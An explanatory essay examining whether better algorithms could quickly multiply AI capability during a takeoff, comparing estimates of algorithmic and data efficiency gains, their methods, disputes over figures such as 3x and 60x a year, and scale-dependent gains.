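# Can better algorithms suddenly make AI 2 to 100 times more capable? How to judge and argue about the assumption

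## What the assumption says and what exactly is multiplied

Developers make AI systems more capable by using more computing power and by finding methods that turn computing power into ability more efficiently. Many forecasts of a fast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, rest almost entirely on better methods. Making more chips requires factories that take years to build, whereas a better training method can be used in the next training run. Proponents therefore argue that if AI systems take over the work of finding such methods, AI capability might double, or rise tenfold or a hundredfold, within weeks or months on existing chips.

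*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Scott Alexander explains the arithmetic behind its central assumption in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). If computing power stays constant and automated researchers make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves five times as fast, because better algorithms have supplied about half of the progress since 2020.

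The ten in that sentence multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress, so researchers get through about a year of ordinary progress every month or so. The sentence is easy to misread as saying that AI becomes ten times as capable or ten times cheaper to train. The three readings describe changes of enormously different sizes.

### Training compute and the scaling curve

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that chips carry out while training a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forecasters usually count in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten.

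Performance rises fairly predictably with training compute, a relationship called the *scaling curve*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, illustrates it with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

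*Algorithmic progress* shifts that curve. It means changes in architecture, training method or data that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A 2x improvement, which Amodei calls a 2x "compute multiplier", cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million, and of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million. Amodei says frontier companies regularly find such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and every once in a while 10x. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks better data may account for most of this progress. *Software progress* is the better name when the share due to data matters.

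Let f(C) be the performance that the old method reaches with training compute C. If a new method reaches f(k × C) with the same C, then k is its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. *Effective compute* is k × C. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives the example of a later model that uses twice the compute and has algorithms that need only half as much compute for the same performance. Its effective compute is four times that of the earlier model. A gain is *scale-dependent* if k varies with C, as it does for methods that help large training runs far more than small ones.

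The weak point is the phrase "the same performance". No single benchmark faithfully compares a weak model with a drastically stronger one, so METR instead imagined a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. The choice of measure can change the answer a great deal. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. An easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early models could have reached it just by adding compute, while a hard enough target would have made algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress.

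The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that effective compute is meaningless without an underlying capability metric. It also says that treating training compute as one number that determines ability looks "increasingly fraught", though it still uses the measure. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore always a gain on a particular test, so a claim that leaves out the test is incomplete.

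### Four things a "10x gain" can mean

Someone who announces a 10x gain may mean that developers can reach the same score with a tenth of the training compute. They may mean that a finished model costs a tenth as much to run. Amodei notes, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at roughly a tenth of the price. They may mean that research goes ten times as fast. Or they may mean a *capability gain*, a rise in what the model can do, measured by a benchmark, an index that merges many benchmarks, or the length of task it completes.

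DistilBERT shows how much these measures can differ. It is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and only 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a gain of about 33x in training compute, but probably less than 2x in running cost, which falls roughly in line with the number of parameters. Capability fell slightly, and nobody's research became 33 times faster. The 33x figure also leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, without which DistilBERT could not have existed.

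Distillation is also the clearest reason why an old result can take less compute to match while the best models don't improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, from *frontier progress*, improvement in the best performance of any model. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it speeds up catch-up but cannot by itself advance the frontier. Takeoff forecasts are about the frontier, but catch-up is much easier to measure. It takes only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute, whereas measuring frontier progress requires guessing how an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it.

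Greater efficiency leads to a more capable model if the developer spends the savings on more training. On Amodei's illustrative curve, a developer with $10 million and a 10x compute multiplier can train a model that scores 40% for $1 million, or spend the full $10 million and reach 60%. Amodei says companies spend the full amount because a smarter model is worth so much to them. The tenfold efficiency gain then raises the score by 20 percentage points, which is far less than a tenfold increase.

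Research speed is the easiest of the four to confuse with something else, because forecasters also express it as a multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks of algorithmic work without AI help that equal one week with it, when neither project adds much compute. It estimates the multiplier at 5 for an AI that can replace the best human coder, 25 for one that can replace the best human AI researcher, 250 for one vastly better than that researcher, and 2,000 for a general superintelligence.

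Research can keep up such a speed only while there are improvements left to find. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year, and then research suddenly goes 100 times as fast, so the cost halves every 3.65 days. After perhaps five to ten halvings, the researchers run into diminishing returns and hard limits. By then, 18 to 37 days of research at 100x speed have made training 32 to about 1,000 times as efficient, and efficiency levels off.

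Similar figures add to the confusion because they can measure different things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), all close to 3x or 4x a year, which makes them easy to mistake for independent confirmation of one fact. Two of them, from Epoch AI and Amodei, are about the cost of training, and Byrnes thinks even those two describe different things. The third is about the cost of running a model, and Byrnes attributes that figure mostly to distillation.

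### Four questions to put to a claim

The meaning of a multiplier depends on what it multiplies, over what period, whether computing power stays fixed or grows, and whether the gain comes from one discovery or many. A surprising number of impressive multipliers look quite different once these details are clear.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, a project called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, so the cost of reaching that 2019 level of ability has fallen roughly 600x. Byrnes guesses that about 6x of the saving came from cheaper chips, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the code to the hardware, and 8x from better data. The last three are the software part, and together they give about 100x, or a little under 2x a year. This breakdown is a rough plausibility check and could easily be off, but it describes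 many changes that produced steady yearly gains rather than a sudden 600x improvement.

A forecasting question can settle all four points in advance. METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record at predicting world events) how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The number multiplies a growth rate, the period is two years, extra chips count towards the total, and any mix of discoveries qualifies. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The sample was tiny, and METR found signs that some participants had understood the terms differently even though the question was carefully defined.

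A threefold acceleration also produces more than three times as much growth in a year, because growth compounds. If effective compute ordinarily grew tenfold a year, tripling the pace would make it grow a thousandfold a year.

The assumption of fixed computing power deserves particular suspicion, because developers made almost all past gains while their training runs were growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress after AI has fully automated AI research. It assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software, then holds compute constant and lets the software half continue. This is a natural way to set up the problem, but it is only safe if the software gains did not depend on the growth in compute, as they would have if the improvements worked better at larger scale.

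### How much time a multiplier is worth

If efficiency ordinarily improves by a factor of g each year, a gain by a factor of m equals log m ÷ log g years of ordinary progress. Estimates of g vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated 3x a year, but only for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's more recent best guess for all stages of training is 10x. MIRI gets about 60x for catch-up progress from one way of averaging models released between 2023 and 2025.

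| Ordinary rate of progress | A 2x gain is worth | A 10x gain is worth | A 100x gain is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10x a year | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60x a year | 2 months | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

A gain is "sudden" only if it is faster than the ordinary rate of progress, and nobody agrees on that rate. Suppose someone predicts a 2x gain in three months. If the ordinary rate is 3x a year, that is two and a half times the normal pace. At 10x a year it is barely above normal, and at 60x a year it would be a slowdown. A large enough gain would be sudden at any of these rates. For example, a 100x gain in one month would be about 50 times the normal pace at the slowest rate and more than 13 times at the fastest. A takeoff forecaster also can't simply use the 60x rate, because it describes how quickly cheap models reach levels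 that expensive ones reached before them.

The same table shows why it matters whether "10x" refers to an efficiency gain or to the speed of research. At 3x a year, a 10x efficiency gain is about two years of ordinary progress. Research that goes ten times as fast divides every entry in the table by ten, so a 100x gain takes five months. If research continued at that speed for a full year without diminishing returns, efficiency would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

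The formula leaves out one delay. A better method does nothing for a model's abilities until somebody trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project didn't add this step to its forecasting model until its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast.

### Where people stand

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI able to do all of AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software. It depends on the *returns to software research*, or r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and they think it probably is. Others agree that the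 gains are real but think they depend on computing power, either for training runs or for testing research ideas (*experiment compute*). Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt such an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude. Ho also expects strong bottlenecks, yet gives something like a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude in a single year. Byrnes combines two views that are less often held together. He thinks that learning algorithms for language models have probably improved by less than 10x since 2018, once the Transformer (the architecture behind today's models) was in place, but that a future kind of AI that needs little data and little compute could take off suddenly. Some people think the numbers are too poor to rely on much at all. One commenter on MIRI's post called its method unreliable because the results varied wildly between capability levels,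 and Ho, whose own papers supply several of the standard estimates, says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy".

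## Estimating how fast efficiency has improved

Researchers estimate the ordinary rate of progress in two main ways, both using data from existing models. Ho, who surveyed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, calls them "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the datasets are small and partly guesswork.

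### Lines on a graph

In the simpler method, the researcher picks a score, lists every model that reaches it in order of release, and keeps only those that took less training compute than any earlier model on the list. A line through the remaining models shows how fast the compute required to reach that score is falling.

In MIRI's post on catch-up progress, Aaron Scher gives an example with just two models. By Scher's estimate, Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, performs better and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 46-fold a year.

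This method requires no assumptions about how compute turns into performance, but two or three models can determine a whole trend line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that treating this as a trend gives an improvement by a factor of 5¹² a year, or about 244 million.

### Fitting a statistical model

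The other method uses all the models at once. The standard example is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the source of the 3x-a-year figure that most forecasts start from. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The measure of performance was *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. They started from a known scaling law:

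L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other constants come from the fit. To model algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that each year has the same effect as a larger model and more text. They replaced N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b even if physical compute stays constant.

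The required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives almost the same range, 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000x. This often-quoted figure deserves less trust than the yearly rate. The researchers call the extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. Compounding also makes the total very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, lengthening the halving time from 7.5 to 8.4 months reduces the total from about 22,000x to about 7,400x.

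Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of efficiency gains changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and only 2017 stood out clearly. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, although they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had.

### Whitfill's objection

The statistical method calculates growth rates by division. The growth rate b, for example, is the fall in loss associated with each passing year divided by the fall associated with more data. If the fit underestimates how much extra data helps, it overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, because it counts some of the improvement from data as improvement over time.

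Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this could happen. The equation treats every developer in a given year as equally efficient, but some have better methods than others, and they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If a company with excellent algorithms stops at a modest training run because that is enough to beat its rivals, the most efficient models tend to be the smaller ones. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. If the companies with the best methods instead do the largest training runs, some of the improvement from their methods is attributed to scale, and the estimate is too low.

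Whitfill doesn't know which effect is larger, but has one piece of evidence that the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed find that β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine, and 2.7x a year would shrink to about 1.12x. Whitfill stresses that this is only a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

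Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The sizes of these errors depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Ho has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But a rate as low as 1.12x is hard to believe, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates the implied improvement at 2x to 5x a year, without using the disputed equation. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, because OpenAI trained it before MMLU existed.

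Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses the compute and the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that the gain from a better algorithm depends heavily on the amount of compute.

### A newer fit on many benchmarks

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is weak evidence of whether it can write software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined scores from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained with the same recipe. They then measured how fast b rose among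 the most capable models.

It rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. This result depends on k, which was estimated from just twelve models in three families, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 family implies a gain of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family 20x. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got about 9x.

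### The dispute over 60x a year

Scher preferred to draw lines on a graph, using models from 2023 to 2025. Each line represented one capability level, set at every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. The median line fell by 16x a year. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted most was 57x, which MIRI rounded to 60x in its headline. Scher's own overall estimate is lower, at about 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

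That average depends heavily on one line. For models that score at least 45, the required compute appeared to fall by about 30,000x a year. Without that line, the same weights give an average of about 25x.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two models were driving the result, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next one to reach it looks like a huge advance. For example, Grok 3 is the first model on the line for a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

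Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. Shah agreed that the claim about those models had been wrong, but thought it telling that removing so little data moved the average so much.

Shah objected more broadly to the spread of the results, which ran from 1.15x to over 19,000x a year depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher accepted. In Scher's own checks, only three models define the line for a score of 10 points, and removing one of them can change its slope to anything from 1.15x to about 10 million x. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the numbers are still well above 3x.

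Shah also gave reasons to think the estimates are too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also tend to "reason" at length before answering, which takes more compute when they run, so comparing training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks. Scher first replied that inventing reasoning was algorithmic progress, just as inventing the Transformer was, but allowed that the extra running compute might make the comparison unfair.

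By the end, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Both thought 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, and their forecasts for the following year were similar. The 16x median is the better number from the exchange because it hardly depends on the strangest lines, but it is still a rate of catch-up, not of frontier progress.

### Current best guesses

Ho's best guess of 10x a year has an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes gains from what developers do to a model after pre-training. Early reasoning models, for instance, gained roughly 10x in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But companies publish so little about the compute they use after pre-training that nobody has measured a reliable trend. Ho admits that the guess might change from one day to the next.

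*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a much lower figure of about 2.5x a year, pooled from four estimates, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli prioritizes the compute needed to *run* a model at a given level of capability, because that determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

The choice strongly affects takeoff forecasts. Tadepalli simulated AI progress many times under different assumptions to see whether a software intelligence explosion would follow. The efficiency rate alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

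### Why the price of using AI is a different quantity

The most precise-looking trend is in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

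Using 13x as the rate of algorithmic progress in a takeoff forecast would be a mistake, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75x a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score was falling 5x to 10x a year. They tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware by looking only at open models, where competition affects the trend less, and adjusting for hardware prices. This left about 3x a year.

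A newer model can take less compute to train but cost more to run. The newer Qwen model in Scher's example took an eleventh of the training compute of the older one, but it writes about seven times as much text on the index. Scher estimates that running the whole index costs about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds the same effect across the market. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of only about 2.1 a year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' text use grew faster than the price of text fell. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the estimated yearly price trend of 0.73 log points by 0.49.

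Cheaper use does matter for takeoff, since the same chips can then run more AI researchers. It doesn't make the best model any better.

### How much of the gain is really data

At 10x a year, efficiency would improve a millionfold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Ho finds it hard to believe that the differences between their algorithms made training a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a more elaborate design, but it is recognisably the same kind of network.

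Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on more or less raw web pages. Now they filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture, use AI to write some of it, and tailor it to the tasks they want the model to do well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, which supplies data to the industry, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

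Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by combining the known improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018. Leaving aside the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, the largest is mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Byrnes credits it with 2x to 3x, credits five smaller changes with less than 1.5x together, and allows another 2x for techniques that the experiments left out. The total is less than 10x since 2018, far less than improvement of 3x a year would produce.

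Engineers have also made training code run much faster on given chips, but Byrnes points out that this has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips do 60% of the work they could do in theory. The company buys more chips, and coordinating them lowers the figure to 40%, until better engineering restores it to 60%. Someone inside the company might call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Multiplying the 1.5x by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of 4x a year includes some of this double counting.

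Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and knowledgeable readers disagreed with him. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Byrnes's main source hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that the reader thought was worth about 2x by itself. The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, and without distillation. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference equally well. The example doesn't settle whether data or algorithms made the difference, but it supports Whitfill. An older model was about ten times as efficient as newer ones, so a model's release date is a poor guide to the quality of its developer's methods.

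Better training data also explains some estimates better than others. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of texts, and Byrnes thinks better data helps only slightly with that. It helps much more with the benchmarks behind the newer, higher estimates. But data may not be the whole explanation, because Ho and colleagues still got 6x after leaving out the distilled models they could identify.

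### Whether data gains could come suddenly

A forecast of sudden gains assumes that researchers can repeat past improvements much faster. Some data improvements only work once. For example, developers got an easy gain by removing duplicated text from their web data, as Tadepalli notes. Data from human experts takes time to produce however fast the AI researchers are, because people have to write it. Distillation can keep improving small models, since each new generation of large models is a better teacher, but developers have to build those large models first.

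AI-generated data is the exception, because automated researchers could write practice problems and build training environments (simulated tasks with automatic grading) far faster than people can. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. AI-generated data is the most plausible way for data to produce a sudden gain, but generating and checking it takes compute. Someone who forecasts a 10x gain from better data should explain where the data will come from and how much compute it will take to make.

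### The estimates side by side

A takeoff forecast depends on how fast the best models would improve if training compute stopped growing, and none of these studies measures exactly that. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues comes closest, because it follows the most capable models and leaves out distilled ones. For frontier models, an efficiency gain of 3x to 10x a year is a reasonable working assumption. A 10x gain within three months would be far faster than that.

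| Source | Quantity | Period | Method | Yearly rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | Treats all developers in a year as equally efficient |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability score, without distilled models | Up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6x (1x to 50x) | Relies on three Llama families |
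| MIRI | Training compute for a given index score (catch-up) | 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16x median, 57x weighted average | A few models can determine a line |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Training compute for a given capability, all stages | Recent years | Judgement based on a survey | 10x (2x to 50x) | Little public data on compute used after pre-training |
| Tadepalli | Compute for a given task, mainly for running models | Mixed | Pool of four estimates | 2.5x (1.5x to 7.5x) | Combines training and running efficiency |
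| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score on open models, net of hardware | Recent years | Price trend | 3x | Few models over a short period |
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a given score | Since 2023 | Cheapest model that reaches the score | 13x | Includes cheaper chips and competition |
| Zhu | Price of AI use, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | Price index | 2.1x | Changes with the choice of benchmarks |

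## Checking whether the gain survives when compute is fixed

The estimates of 3x to 10x a year apply to a takeoff on existing chips only if the gains did not depend on growing training runs. If many of the gains did, part of what looks like better algorithms may come from more compute.

### A parallel shift or a steeper curve

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with training compute C, the new method reaches it with C ÷ f(C). For example, if f(10²⁰) is 2, the new method needs 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP.

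On a graph of loss against training compute, with logarithmic scales and after subtracting the loss that no model can remove, each method's results fall roughly on a straight, downward-sloping line. The gain is the horizontal gap between the old method's line and the new one's. If the lines are parallel, the gap is the same everywhere and a small test is enough to measure it, but if the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows.

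A little algebra gives the rate. Suppose the two lines are

old method: L − E = a × C^(−α)

new method: L − E = b × C^(−β)

Finding the compute at which each method reaches the same loss gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing as compute grows, even without further inventions. A method with a steeper line can also start out worse than the old one. It then looks harmful in a small test and helps only in runs that use more compute than the point where the lines cross.

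### The MIT experiments

Gundlach and colleagues first tested the many small improvements made to the Transformer since 2017. They trained a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than 2x. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44x. A modern optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, to an earlier point in each layer.

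These gains didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the newer components removed. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version would be 3.55x as efficient, but they measured 1.33x. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, where multiplication predicts 21.7x and they measured 7.9x. They explain this by the way the parts of a system fit one another. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run worse than the Model T did, which would make the modern engine look more important than it was.

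The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x and 7.9x come from trend lines fitted across many training runs, and comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7x and 5.9x. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also found a much smaller shortfall. Combining three improvements in a model with about 50 million parameters gave 3.48x, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.65x. So forecasters can't safely multiply reported gains, and they have no standard discount to apply.

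In a second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Loss fell faster with compute for the Transformers, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTMs. The Transformer was 7.9x as efficient at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one, and the trend implies about 77x at the compute levels of 2017. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage f(C) is proportional to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles each time C rises tenfold. The modern and Retro Transformers had almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089).

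*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found one other scale-dependent change, which involves no new architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase model size and training data about equally. The two recipes perform about the same at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but above that Kaplan's does worse because it trains large models on too little data. The formula in *On the Origin* puts the gain from switching to Chinchilla's recipe at about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and 7x at 10²³ FLOP.

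Gundlach and colleagues then combined everything to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023. The total is 3,360x.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a log scale because the factors multiply. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together give a gain of about 20x. Chips following Moore's law would have improved by more than that in ten years.

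### How far to trust the reconstruction

The experiments were tiny. Gundlach and colleagues did the final ones in three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017, and no run used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 352x comes from extrapolating four to five orders of magnitude beyond that, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls such extrapolation heroic. Small errors in the slopes lead to very large errors in the estimated gain. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than measured, the 3,360x could fall anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the lines fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain throughout that range, so that finding is much more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

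The slope of the LSTM's line is also uncertain, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. Similarly, researchers long believed that an older optimizer was inherently worse for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that almost closed the gap.

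The reconstruction also leaves out better data and everything developers do to a model after pre-training, a serious omission for anyone interested in current progress. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that work better as compute grows can't explain that improvement, but better data probably can. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which implied a gain of 2x to 5x a year, is also close to a fixed-compute test. Some of that gain may come from training on text that larger models wrote, but the result is hard to reconcile with near-zero progress at fixed compute.

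Nobody has measured f(C) for reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that it depends on scale, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, and a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has nothing to learn from. The article also mentions an opposite case, a study which found that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

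### Is mixture-of-experts worth 2x or much more?

The 2x gain assumed for mixture-of-experts may be the weakest number in the reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with compute. If so, 88% is too low.

The best evidence for this is in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models and compared mixture-of-experts with "dense" models, which use the whole network for every word. The gain from mixture-of-experts grew as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts at a time, and for any given design it also grew with training compute. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

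A test of the prediction compared two models trained on the same trillion tokens (word fragments). The mixture-of-experts model, which used 0.85 billion parameters for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion while using about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain can be well above 2x, but weaker evidence that the gain grows, because that trend was fitted to the smaller runs and this comparison adds only one data point.

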